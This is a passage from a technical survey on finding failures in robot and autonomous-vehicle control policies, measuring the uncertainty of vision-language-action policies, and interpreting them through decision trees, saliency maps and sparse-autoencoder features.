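The sampler may also miss situations within the prior. It moves in small steps, so if a wide range of unlikely tasks separates two groups of interesting ones, it may stay in one group for the whole search. Starting several searches from different tasks reduces this risk but does not remove it. Booth and colleagues warn that a system may have defects even if the search finds no bad examples, and that users may then trust the system too much.

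Most searches also need a simulator, and its errors can hide a behaviour or produce one that the real robot would not show. Zhou and colleagues point out that a real robot can perform the runs instead. But if each run of an arm took 30 seconds, 10,000 runs would take about three and a half days without a break.

The RoCUS paper also claims that the method helps people form better mental models of robots, but its experiments had no human participants. Its own researchers found the leftward bias and the problem with the divider, and they already knew the controllers well. A suitable test would show some people RoCUS's samples and others random runs, then ask both groups to predict what the robot will do in new situations.

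*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) uses a model of how people learn from examples to explain an image classifier. The model is used to choose the training images most likely to lead a person to the same answer as the classifier, even when that answer is wrong. RoCUS does not model the viewer, so it cannot predict whether ten samples are enough to convey a pattern or whether they will suggest a false one.

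### Sampling from the failures

If the behaviour of interest is failure, the samples should come from the distribution

p(x | failure) ∝ p(x) × [1 if x leads to a failure, otherwise 0]

where x is a series of disturbances, such as sensor errors. Failures may be so rare that random runs hardly ever produce one. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore trains a program by reinforcement learning to choose disturbances that cause a failure, with a higher reward for more probable ones. It often settles on one way of making the system fail and repeats it.

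Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced DiFS, which uses a diffusion model to generate a wider variety of failures:

1. The program simulates random disturbances and measures how close each run comes to failure.
2. It trains the diffusion model to generate disturbances for a given distance from failure.
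3. It asks the model for disturbances closer to failure and simulates them.
4. It retrains the model on the most dangerous runs so far and repeats the process until enough of them fail.

Delecki and colleagues checked the results against 1,000 failures found by running huge numbers of random simulations. Finding these failures for a simulated moon lander took two billion runs, or 520 days on a single processor core, because the lander missed its pad in fewer than one in a million runs. In the table, coverage is the share of those 1,000 failures that are close to a generated example.

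| System | Method | Generated runs that failed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| | AST | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 ground-collision autopilot | DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| | AST | 41% | 0.2% |

For the lander, AST caused failures more reliably but revealed hardly any of the ways the lander can fail. Fixing only those failures would leave most of the problem unsolved.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied AST and DiFS to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scene, a car cuts in front of the truck while sensor noise distorts the car's apparent position. Random noise caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15 per cent. After 1,000 training runs each, AST caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 new runs and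 DiFS in 3.1 per cent. DiFS generated much more probable noise than AST, and its collisions were more varied. It may have caused fewer collisions because its training was short, since it had 100,000 runs to learn from in the lander experiment.

None of these percentages is the truck's actual risk of a collision, because the programs choose the noise to cause one. The noise model also describes the largest errors that a sensor specification would permit, not the errors of a particular sensor. The collisions themselves are the useful result. The truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid four of the nine that DiFS found. Warner and colleagues count the other five as failures of the planner.

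### Failures of learned policies

The lander, the F-16 and the truck all have controllers that engineers designed by hand. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, sampled failures of neural policies that steer by camera images, and then used the failures to repair the policies. The method gives each situation φ a weight of roughly

p(φ) × exp(−max(0, J* − J))

where J is the cost of the run and J* is the cost at which a run counts as a failure. With J* = 10, a run with a cost of 12 keeps its full prior weight, while one with a cost of 8 keeps 14 per cent. The program can therefore learn from near misses on its way to the failures.

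RADIUM repairs the policy by sampling new weights in the same way, giving higher probability to weights that are close to the original ones and avoid the failures found so far. Since a repaired policy may fail in new situations, RADIUM alternates between searching for failures and repairing the policy. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) applied an earlier version of this method to systems such as drone swarms.

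The camera-based tests covered driving, drone flight and grasping. RADIUM's main version chooses its next step by calculating how a small change in the situation would change the cost. This requires a simulator that is differentiable throughout, including the rendering of camera images. Dawson and colleagues had to write their own because standard driving simulators such as CARLA are not fully differentiable. A second version works with any simulator but generally produced less robust results in the tests without cameras.

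They then tested a driving policy on a physical one-tenth-scale car. The failures predicted in simulation also happened on the car, and the repaired policy failed a fifth as often as the original in 20 randomly chosen situations. The size of the improvement is uncertain with so few situations, since the same ratio could come from five failures against one or fifteen against three. The policies in the camera-based simulations had at most 266,000 adjustable weights, far fewer than a VLA policy has, so the results do not show whether the method would work on a policy that large.

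Where no accurate simulator exists, each run on the real robot has to be informative. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024) starts with many runs in a rough simulator and uses Bayesian inference to choose a few situations to test on the real robot. A GP fitted to the results predicts where failures are likely, and further real runs improve its predictions. The paper applies this method to a diffusion policy that controls an arm pushing a T-shaped block. The simulator's errors matter less here because the real runs can correct them.

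Engineers can also start with a failure that has already happened. *Fail2Progress* (2025) uses real failures to generate new training situations, again by approximating a posterior. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a program that takes one failed run, such as a car hitting an obstacle on a track, and simulates similar situations to find others that end in the same crash. It also looks for the smallest change that would have prevented the crash. If moving one obstacle slightly is enough, the engineer knows which part of the scene to examine first, even though the policy remains a black box.

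## Measuring what a learned policy does not know

A search in simulation can only find failures among the situations it covers, and a working robot will encounter others. A score computed from each new observation could indicate when the policy is acting outside its training data. Vision-language-action (VLA) policies do not produce such a score by themselves, and the movements they output have the same form whether the scene is familiar or not.

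### Why varied actions do not show ignorance

A policy such as SmolVLA starts from random noise, so an engineer can run it several times on the same observation and measure how much the actions vary. But all the samples come from one fixed set of weights. In the earlier example of demonstrators who passed a pallet on either side, the samples should keep splitting between left and right, however much data the policy has seen.

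Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a standard formula to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. For an action a and weights θ drawn from their posterior:

Var(a) = average over θ of Var(a | θ) + variance over θ of E(a | θ)

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic uncertainty. Suppose −1 means left and +1 means right, and two sets of weights, A and B, fit the training data equally well.

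| Situation | Policy A | Policy B | Variance within each policy | Variance between the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators split evenly | −1 or +1 | −1 or +1 | 1 | 0 |
| No demonstrator met a pallet | always −1 | always +1 | 0 | 1 |

An engineer who samples only from policy A sees a large spread in the first situation, which needs no warning, and none in the second, which needs one.

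The spread of a policy's actions can still indirectly reflect what the policy does not know. In an experiment by Keller and colleagues, SmolVLA's actions varied more on tasks without demonstrations, and ranking tasks by action entropy matched their order by number of demonstrations with a correlation of 0.64. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21, while a score based on two policies still reached 0.82.

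### Comparing two policies step by step

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) introduced that two-policy score, called velocity-field disagreement (VFD), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. They fine-tune one pretrained policy twice on the same data, randomly reordered each time. VFD then compares the resulting policies while they refine noise into actions.

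At each refinement step, a policy outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the unfinished actions should change. Let s run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for finished actions, and let u₁ and u₂ be the two policies' velocities. Under certain regularity conditions, the difference between their action distributions is

D = ∫ s/(1 − s) × E‖u₁(xₛ) − u₂(xₛ)‖² ds

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and xₛ is a set of unfinished actions from the first policy. The program refines some noise with the first policy and, along the way, computes the velocity that the second policy would have chosen for the same unfinished actions. It squares the differences, weights them and adds them up, then swaps the policies and averages the results. The weight is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at s = 0.9, when little noise remains to hide a difference. Two policies that both split evenly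 between left and right have the same velocities, so their disagreement is zero.

The average divergence between pairs of policies is an approximate upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty. The approximation is rough with only two policies. Both also start from the same pretrained weights, so they may share a gap in knowledge and choose the same wrong action.

Römer and colleagues tested VFD on the ten long tasks of LIBERO, a simulation benchmark for household manipulation. Tasks with higher VFD scores tended to have lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.71 for SmolVLA and −0.53 and −0.44 for two larger policies.

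They also use VFD to decide which demonstrations to collect, in a procedure called SAVE. In each round, the program scores many possible starting scenes and averages the scores by task. It draws a task with probability proportional to the average raised to a chosen power, then requests a demonstration from that task's most uncertain scene. With averages of 3, 2 and 1 and a power of 2.5, the first task gets 70 per cent of the requests and the last gets 4 per cent. The random draw keeps a few odd scenes from using up all the requests. After 150 demonstrations of three tasks on a real arm, the average success rate, including partial credit for completed stages, was 47 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the best alternative.

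During a run, a high VFD can also trigger an alarm. The next table shows results on the real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that do not, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Extra computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Four policies | 78% | 251 ms |
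| Two policies | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two policies, compared at one refinement step | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy and a copy with random noise in its weights | 68% | 29 ms |

Across these and two simulated tests, VFD with two policies had a balanced accuracy of 72 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the best alternative, a novelty detector called logpZO. VFD raised a false alarm in 19 per cent of successful runs, compared with 42 per cent for logpZO. If these figures are averages over the same tests, VFD caught about 63 per cent of the failures and logpZO about 70 per cent, so VFD's advantage came from fewer false alarms.

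### Small random changes to the weights

Adding noise to a copy of the policy avoids the cost of training a second one. Lee and Har use a structured version of this idea, called perturbation-based failure detection (PFD). It replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (σ / √d) A Bᵀ

where d is the number of inputs, σ sets the strength of the change, and A and B are narrow random matrices with r columns each. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, an unrestricted random change needs four million random numbers, while this one needs 256,000 with r = 64.

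PFD uses the original policy and four copies with slightly altered weights, which stay fixed for the whole run. All five start from the same noise, so only the weights differ. The score is the variance of their planned actions, and the robot carries out the original policy's plan. Small changes to the weights should hardly matter where the training data determine the right action, but elsewhere the copies may disagree.

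Lee and Har compared PFD with other scores on the π0.5 policy. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random failed run has a higher score than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated test consisted of 6,000 runs on LIBERO-PRO, which changes objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. In the real-world test, the policy learned to pick up a green cup and then had to pick up a black one.

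| Score | AUROC, LIBERO-PRO | AUROC, real arm |
|---|---|---|
| PFD | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.948 |

PFD had a higher AUROC than the variance of sampled actions in all 12 parts of LIBERO-PRO, but the entropy of sampled actions did better than PFD in six of them. A score that mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty can therefore still predict failures. On the real arm, random network distillation did best. It trains a small network to imitate a fixed random one on familiar inputs and treats a large error as a sign of novelty. Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure mostly coincided in such a simple setting. The real test had only 50 runs, too few to show reliably whether PFD or the variance of sampled actions predicts failures better.

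PFD also depends heavily on σ. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where raising it to 0.3 reduced the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.40. Lee and Har needed failed runs to choose these values, although PFD requires no training. The score has no fixed scale because a larger σ also changes how much the copies disagree. In addition, random changes of a chosen size are not samples from the posterior.

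### A Gaussian process on one frozen policy

Keller and colleagues use kernel-variance heads, small programs that compare the policy's internal vectors for a new observation with those for its training demonstrations. This requires neither a second policy nor changes to the policy's weights. During setup, the program runs the demonstrations through the frozen policy once, collects the vectors and rescales them. The score is the GP variance given earlier, so it is close to zero near a training example and close to one far from all of them.

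One head, KV-CTX, reads the output of the vision-language network. It averages the vectors separately for each camera and for the instruction, appends eight numbers for the robot's state, and compresses the resulting 2,888 numbers to 512. The other head, KV-DEC, reads 480 numbers from the action expert just before the expert finishes the actions, so most of the refinement has to run first.

The main experiment used SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, the same ten long tasks as before. The policy began with demonstrations of three of these tasks and of 30 tasks from other parts of LIBERO. Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment with three separately trained policies. For comparison, they computed VFD and GU, an older score that fits a normal distribution to actions from two policies.

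| | KV-CTX | KV-DEC | VFD | GU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies needed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rank correlation with failure, by task | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Success after 75 requested demonstrations | 65.7% | 61.8% | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| New demonstrations among the 75 | 75 | 75 | 69 | 63 |
| Extra computing time per training round | 1 min | 12 min | 44 min | 45 min |
| Time to score 500 situations | 0.8 min | 8.9 min | 38.8 min | 13.8 min |

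Random requests gave a final success rate of 54.7 per cent. All four scores gave higher rates, but three repetitions are too few to rank them. VFD also ended below the 67.1 per cent that Römer and colleagues originally reported. Part of the heads' success may come from avoiding repetition. The SAVE program can request a demonstration the policy already has, whereas the variance at a demonstration drops almost to zero once a head includes it.

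KV-CTX took about 0.1 seconds per situation and VFD took 4.7 seconds, so KV-CTX was nearly 50 times faster. KV-DEC was only about four times faster than VFD. The speedup also depends on how thoroughly the program computes VFD, since the shortened version that Römer and colleagues tested added 32 milliseconds to each plan.

### What the benchmark rewards

Keller and colleagues also tried a score that ignores the observation and counts how many demonstrations each task has. Its correlation with failure was 0.82, higher than that of any uncertainty score. Before the policy received more demonstrations, it succeeded in 70 to 88 per cent of runs on the three familiar tasks and almost never on the other seven. A score could therefore correlate well with failure just by separating the familiar tasks from the others.

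Suppose a robot attempts a familiar task and an unfamiliar task 100 times each. It succeeds in 80 runs of the familiar task and in none of the unfamiliar one. A score with the same high value for every unfamiliar run and the same low value for every familiar run has an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting failure. But it gives no information about which 20 runs of the familiar task will fail.

In the experiment, differences between tasks initially explained 71 to 76 per cent of the variance in outcomes, while repeatable differences between starting scenes of the same task explained 3 to 7 per cent. After ten rounds of random requests, differences between tasks explained 27 to 37 per cent and differences between starting scenes 20 to 25 per cent. The remaining 44 per cent or so came from runs of the same scene that ended differently. Within tasks, KV-DEC predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.61, KV-CTX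 with 0.57 and VFD with 0.55.

Recognising an unfamiliar task is still useful, because nobody can count demonstrations for a task the robot has never seen. But the results provide little evidence on whether a score can predict problems during familiar tasks. Keller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting within-task results separately and including the demonstration count as a comparison.

### Finding the unfamiliar input

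To create clear differences within tasks, Keller and colleagues trained new policies on all ten tasks and changed one input at a time. They also gave each input a separate head that reads the vectors before the network mixes them. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a changed starting observation has a higher score than an unchanged one.

| Change | Workspace camera head | Wrist camera head | Instruction head | State head | KV-DEC, all inputs |
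|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction strongly reworded | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Workspace camera shifted 4 cm and turned 6° | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Wrist image black | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Reported hand position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Instruction from another task, its objects missing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

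If only the wrist camera's score rises, an operator knows to check that camera first. The state head also detects the wrong hand position, which the scores for the whole observation mostly miss. In the last row, the combination of instruction and images is new, but none of the separate heads responds because the instruction and the images are each familiar. Heads applied to the vectors after mixing do detect the new combination, with an AUROC of 0.81 for the instruction and 0.99 for the state.

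These scores only partly explain a failure, because the unfamiliar input may not have affected the robot's actions. For example, one misspelt word raises the instruction score as reliably as a translation into German. The source of the unfamiliarity also becomes harder to identify once the robot moves. If the instruction is replaced halfway through a run with one from another task, the robot moves differently, and the camera and state scores rise as well. To find out whether the wrist image caused a failure, an engineer would have to restore the image and run the policy again. Keller and colleagues did not test whether such repairs help.

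### From a score to an alarm

A run produces a score at every step, and a program has to combine these scores to decide whether something is wrong. Averaging over the whole run can hide a short period of trouble. Suppose a failed run scores 1 on 180 steps and 5 on 20 consecutive steps, when the gripper misses a cup. A successful run scores 1.5 on every step except one harmless step, which scores 8.

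| Summary | Failed run | Successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the run | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Highest single step | 5 | 8 |
| Highest average over 20 consecutive steps | 5 | 1.8 |

Only the sliding maximum in the last row ranks the failed run higher. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on OpenVLA, a policy that chooses each of seven movement commands from 256 possible values. Their score is the entropy of these choices, so it measures the spread of a single policy. They added a rule that gives more weight to steps where a command changes direction, because a shaking arm may be failing. They used Bayesian optimisation to tune the window length, this rule and the weight of each command. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure on four sets of LIBERO tasks.

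| Summary | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the run | 0.845 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.468 |
| Sliding maximum, 70 steps | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.699 |
| With extra weight for changes of direction | 0.919 | 0.772 | 0.841 | 0.738 |
| With all settings tuned | 0.936 | 0.793 | 0.811 | 0.838 |

The sliding maximum accounts for most of the gain on the first three sets. Using the highest single step did worse than using the average, as in the example. The tuning gave changes of direction very little weight for Object and Goal, so shaking is not a reliable sign of failure on every task. The tuning also requires labelled failures. Settings tuned only on Spatial gave an AUROC of 0.715 on LIBERO-10.

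Part of the gain may also come from run length. If a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, failed runs last longer and have more chances to reach a high maximum. The window also delays a live alarm, because it averages 70 steps, or about 3.5 seconds, and a sudden rise takes time to affect that average.

### Comparing failure detectors

Some detectors are trained specifically to recognise failure. SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from a policy's internal features in successful and failed runs. It labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the early steps before anything had gone wrong.

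Collecting failures can damage equipment, so Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two scores that need only successful examples. One measures how far the policy's last-layer features f lie from the training data:

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training features. Unlike a GP variance, this distance treats the training data as one cloud, so an observation in a gap between two groups of demonstrations can look familiar. The other score compares successive plans. If a policy plans 50 actions and carries out 20, the remaining 30 should roughly match the first 30 of its next plan. The program divides the mismatch by the arm's speed, because an error of 1 cm matters more during a slow, precise movement. An alarm sounds if either score passes its threshold.

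In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to learning from failures, but they train their detector, VLA-TuG, to recognise what comes before a failure. People marked when each failed run went wrong, and the training leaves out everything after that point. A small recurrent network reads the policy's features over time and outputs a failure score and a likely type of failure, such as a bad grasp. The network adds less than a millisecond per step.

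| | SAFE | VLA-FAIL | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs failed runs for training | yes | no | yes, with the time of failure |
| Threshold limits | false alarms | false alarms | false alarms and late or missed warnings |
| Names the type of failure | no | no | yes |

Researchers have mostly evaluated detectors such as SAFE by AUROC or accuracy at fixed times. Seligmann and colleagues instead report the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures caught. This area depends on how common failures are, so it can't be compared with an AUROC. In about 80 runs of the π0.5 policy on a real task with blocks, comparing plans scored 0.95, the feature distance 0.73 and the combination of the two 0.81. Two slower methods, which draw 32 samples at each step, scored 0.84 and 0.85. On a drawer task, the feature distance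 did slightly better than comparing plans, scoring 0.69 against 0.62, and the combination scored 0.68. The combination is useful mainly because an engineer may not know in advance which score suits a task.

For false alarms, Lee and Har and Seligmann and colleagues set thresholds by conformal prediction on past runs. VLA-TuG's calibration looks for a threshold h that meets two limits at once:

P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

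An early detection is an alarm no later than the marked moment of failure. Podolinsky and colleagues used 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run that produced a guarantee, compared with 57 to 71 per cent for other detectors. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee no longer formally applies, the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86 per cent of such runs, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for the other detectors. The abstract gives the 86 per cent figure for both limits, but the list of contributions gives it only for false alarms.

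Warning times are equally hard to compare. On average, PFD detected failures 56 per cent of the way through a run and the variance of sampled actions detected them 49 per cent of the way through, but the tests were partly different. These averages do not show whether the warnings came in time. If the robot drops a cup 40 per cent of the way through, a warning at either point is too late. Podolinsky and colleagues instead measure time from the marked failure. They report that training on the steps before the failure improved early detection on unseen tasks by up to 30 per cent over the best earlier trained detector.

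Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs. If one run in ten fails, 64 per cent of its alarms are correct. If one in 100 fails, only 14 per cent are, and an operator may start to ignore the alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also calculate a bound on the probability of failure after an alarm.

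### Handing over to a person or a stronger policy

A robot can request help before it starts if it is uncertain. Keller and colleagues simulated this by referring the most uncertain situations to a supervisor, a second policy with more training. They measured the gain in success on a scale where 0 is the gain from referring situations at random and 1 is the gain from choosing them with perfect hindsight.

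On the standard LIBERO-10 scenes, KV-DEC scored 0.51, KV-CTX 0.50, VFD 0.48 and GU 0.42. The demonstration count again did at least as well, with 0.52. Within tasks, no score exceeded 0.11. When Keller and colleagues changed the inputs and trained the supervisor on the same kinds of changes, the within-task scores rose to 0.46 for KV-DEC and 0.40 for both KV-CTX and VFD.

Referral helps only where the supervisor performs better than the original policy. When the wrist camera's image was black, the supervisor succeeded in 50 per cent of runs and the original policy in none. With a strongly reworded instruction, the rates were 58 and 13 per cent. Moving the workspace camera hurt both policies about equally, so referral helped little. When something hid most of the target object, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the original policy. A robot that ranks situations only by its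 own uncertainty cannot tell which of them referral would improve.

A person might do better or worse than this supervisor, which was given the changes in advance and always began from the untouched starting scene. A real operator may have to take over when a cup is already tipping, and every request takes time, but the experiment measured neither of these effects.

### What the scores cannot say

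An unfamiliar input does not always cause failure. In Keller and colleagues' tests, mild noise in the camera images raised the wrist camera's score without reducing the success rate. Some changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure.

A policy can also fail on familiar inputs. Low GP variance means that the training data contains a similar observation, but the policy may not have learned to handle it. Römer and colleagues note that a scene can look simple but involve difficult contact between objects. Some failures are due to chance. If the same starting scene sometimes leads to success and sometimes to failure, no score computed before the run can predict the outcome.

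Most of these scores only rank situations. Replacing every score with its square leaves the AUROC unchanged, so an engineer cannot tell from a high AUROC whether a GP variance of 0.6 means a 60 or a 6 per cent chance of failure. The engineer can estimate that chance by counting failures in past runs. If 30 of 200 runs with scores near 0.6 failed, the estimate for similar runs is 15 per cent. This is the probability of failing the task, which differs from the probability of a collision because a robot can fail by leaving a cup on the table without hitting anything.

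A planner that limits collision risk to 1 per cent needs a collision probability for each motion it considers. KV-CTX computes its score from the observation before the policy chooses an action, so the score is the same whether the arm then moves towards a person or away. The robot can use the score to decide when to stop or ask for help, but it needs a separate model of its surroundings to work out which motions are safe.

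## Reading a policy from its internal features or a simpler copy

An uncertainty score can prompt a robot to stop, but it does not show why the policy chose its action. Engineers can investigate why by copying the policy into a form people can read, marking the parts of the camera image that influence it, or looking for meaningful patterns inside the network. These methods don't need a prior or a posterior.

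### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Policy distillation trains one policy to imitate another. If the copy is a small decision tree, a person can follow each choice as a series of questions, such as whether the pallet is less than 1 m away and whether there is more room on the left.

The obvious approach is to record the network's actions and fit a tree to them. But the tree will make small mistakes, which can take the robot into situations that the recordings do not cover. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which works in rounds:

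1. The network controls the robot in the first round, and the latest tree does so in later rounds. The program records the situations that the robot reaches.
2. For each situation, the program looks up the action the network would have taken.
3. It fits a new tree to all the situations so far, with more weight on those where a mistake would cost most.
4. After several rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

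The weight of a situation is the difference between the estimated values of its best and worst actions. If these values are −3 and −103 beside a pallet, and −3 and −4 in open space, the situation beside the pallet counts 100 times as much.

Trees are also easier to verify than networks. Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree for a toy version of Pong never loses, and that another tree keeps a pole balanced on a cart. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma et al., 2018) uses a network to guide a search for short, readable programs that can drive a simulated racing car. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees Applied to Reinforcement Learning* (Silva et al., 2020) trains trees directly instead of copying a network.

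Decision trees work best with a few meaningful inputs, such as positions and speeds. A color camera image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and testing the brightness of one pixel doesn't help a reader understand the policy. A tree can use a list of detected objects instead, but it then ignores everything else in the image that the network might respond to.

A copy also explains the network only where the two agree. If they choose the same action in 98 per cent of steps, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on every step in less than 2 per cent of 200-step runs. An engineer can avoid this problem by letting the tree control the robot, if it performs well enough.

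### Marking the important parts of an image

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influence a network's output. One method blurs a small patch of the image, reruns the network and measures how much the output changes, then repeats this for every patch. Other methods calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

When a saliency map is bright around a cup, the policy may be responding to the cup, its shadow, or the place on the table where the cup stood in every demonstration. A person who concludes from the map that the policy is reaching for the cup may therefore be wrong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing policies and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute.

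Atrey and colleagues then tested some of these explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and researchers had inferred from saliency maps that a policy aims for gaps in the wall. When Atrey and colleagues moved the gap, the bright area on the map did not reliably move with it. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which must then be tested in separate experiments.

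In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) masked one cell of a grid over the workspace for ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions. Its success rate at passing a cube from one arm to the other fell from 100 to 10 per cent. The policy needs something in that cell, but even an effect this large does not show what.

### Splitting activations into features

Other methods examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In OpenVLA, each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every image patch, word of the instruction and part of the next action. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network represents more quantities than a vector has entries and spreads each quantity over many entries. Researchers call this superposition.

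A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features out of many. Each feature has a fixed direction uᵢ and an activation αᵢ, which is zero when the feature is off. The SAE rebuilds the vector x as

x̂ = c + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

where c is a constant vector. During training, it minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises activations, which keeps most features off. Suppose the vector (3, 3) appears whenever the gripper is about to close. Two features along the axes can rebuild it with activations of 3 each, a total of 6. A single diagonal feature can rebuild it with an activation of 4.24. The penalty is smaller for the single feature, so this recurring pattern tends to get its own feature.

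In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use SAEs in a system called MIND. Their SAE for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active for each vector. They trained it on three to four million vectors for each set of LIBERO tasks. On the Spatial tasks, it left 22 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained at starting positions absent from its training data.

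### Naming a feature and testing the name

Training does not name the features, so people usually name one by looking at the situations in which it is most active and writing down what those situations have in common. MIND instead starts from a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true in it.

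A feature can take a concept as its name if it meets three conditions:

- The concept is true in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the feature fires (its precision).
- The feature fires in at least 5 per cent of the cases where the concept is true (its recall).
- The feature fires at least 50 times.

If several concepts qualify, the program picks the one with the highest recall. It then applies the same conditions to new episodes, where the feature must fire in at least five episodes, with no more than half of the firings in any one.

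Suppose a feature fires in 200 frames, and the gripper is about to close in 186 of them, so the feature's precision is 93 per cent. If the gripper is about to close in 1,000 frames overall, the recall is 19 per cent. The feature is named "gripper closing next", although it stays off in 81 per cent of the frames where the gripper is about to close.

In OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features for decisions and 13 to 28 for states kept their names at new starting positions, depending on the set of tasks. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to individual neurons or to the raw numbers in the vectors, none kept their names. The SAE's advantage was smaller in the action expert of another policy, LingBot-VLA. In a task where two arms lift a pot, the SAE named 28 or 29 decisions, compared with 25 for the raw numbers. This suggests that the part of a policy that generates actions already represents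 some movements in a readable way.

### Steering as a causal test

A feature can match a concept without influencing the robot. Researchers test for influence by steering, which means changing the feature while the robot is running and checking whether its movement changes in the way the concept implies.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this without an SAE. Each neuron they studied adds a fixed vector to the network's computation, and they used the words closest to that vector to guess the neuron's meaning. They then set groups of neurons with similar meanings to a constant value. In simulation, setting the "fast" neurons produced movements 28 per cent larger on average than setting the "slow" ones.

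On a real UR5 arm, the "low" and "slow" groups had the expected effect, but the "high" and "fast" groups had little effect. In the speed test, the program only calculated what the steered policy would have done, while the arm carried out the normal actions.

MIND holds a single feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation throughout a simulated run. Ahmed and colleagues tested 14 movement concepts in OpenVLA. For 12 of them, the share of steps in the named direction rose from 0–25 per cent to 92–100 per cent. The table shows four of these 12 and the two exceptions.

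| Task set and movement | No change | One chosen feature | Other features | Direction learned from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, along +x | 25% | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Object, up | 14% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Goal, along +y | 0% | 97% | 8% | 100% |
| Goal, turning | 14% | 92% | 14% | 99% |
| Spatial, down | 34% | 68% | 33% | 97% |
| Object, down | 35% | 54% | 20% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that the chosen features can influence the arm, because other features at the same multiple barely changed its direction. But the 14 concepts cover only seven different movements, since some appear in several task sets. Each test also covered only six to eight starting positions. Where no feature had kept a concept's name, Ahmed and colleagues steered with the best-matching one, even if its precision was as low as 50 per cent.

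The last column shows that steering with a direction fitted to labelled examples works at least as well. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, also studies which action-relevant features a simple linear rule can read. An SAE's advantage is that it trains without labels, though MIND needs labels later to name the features.

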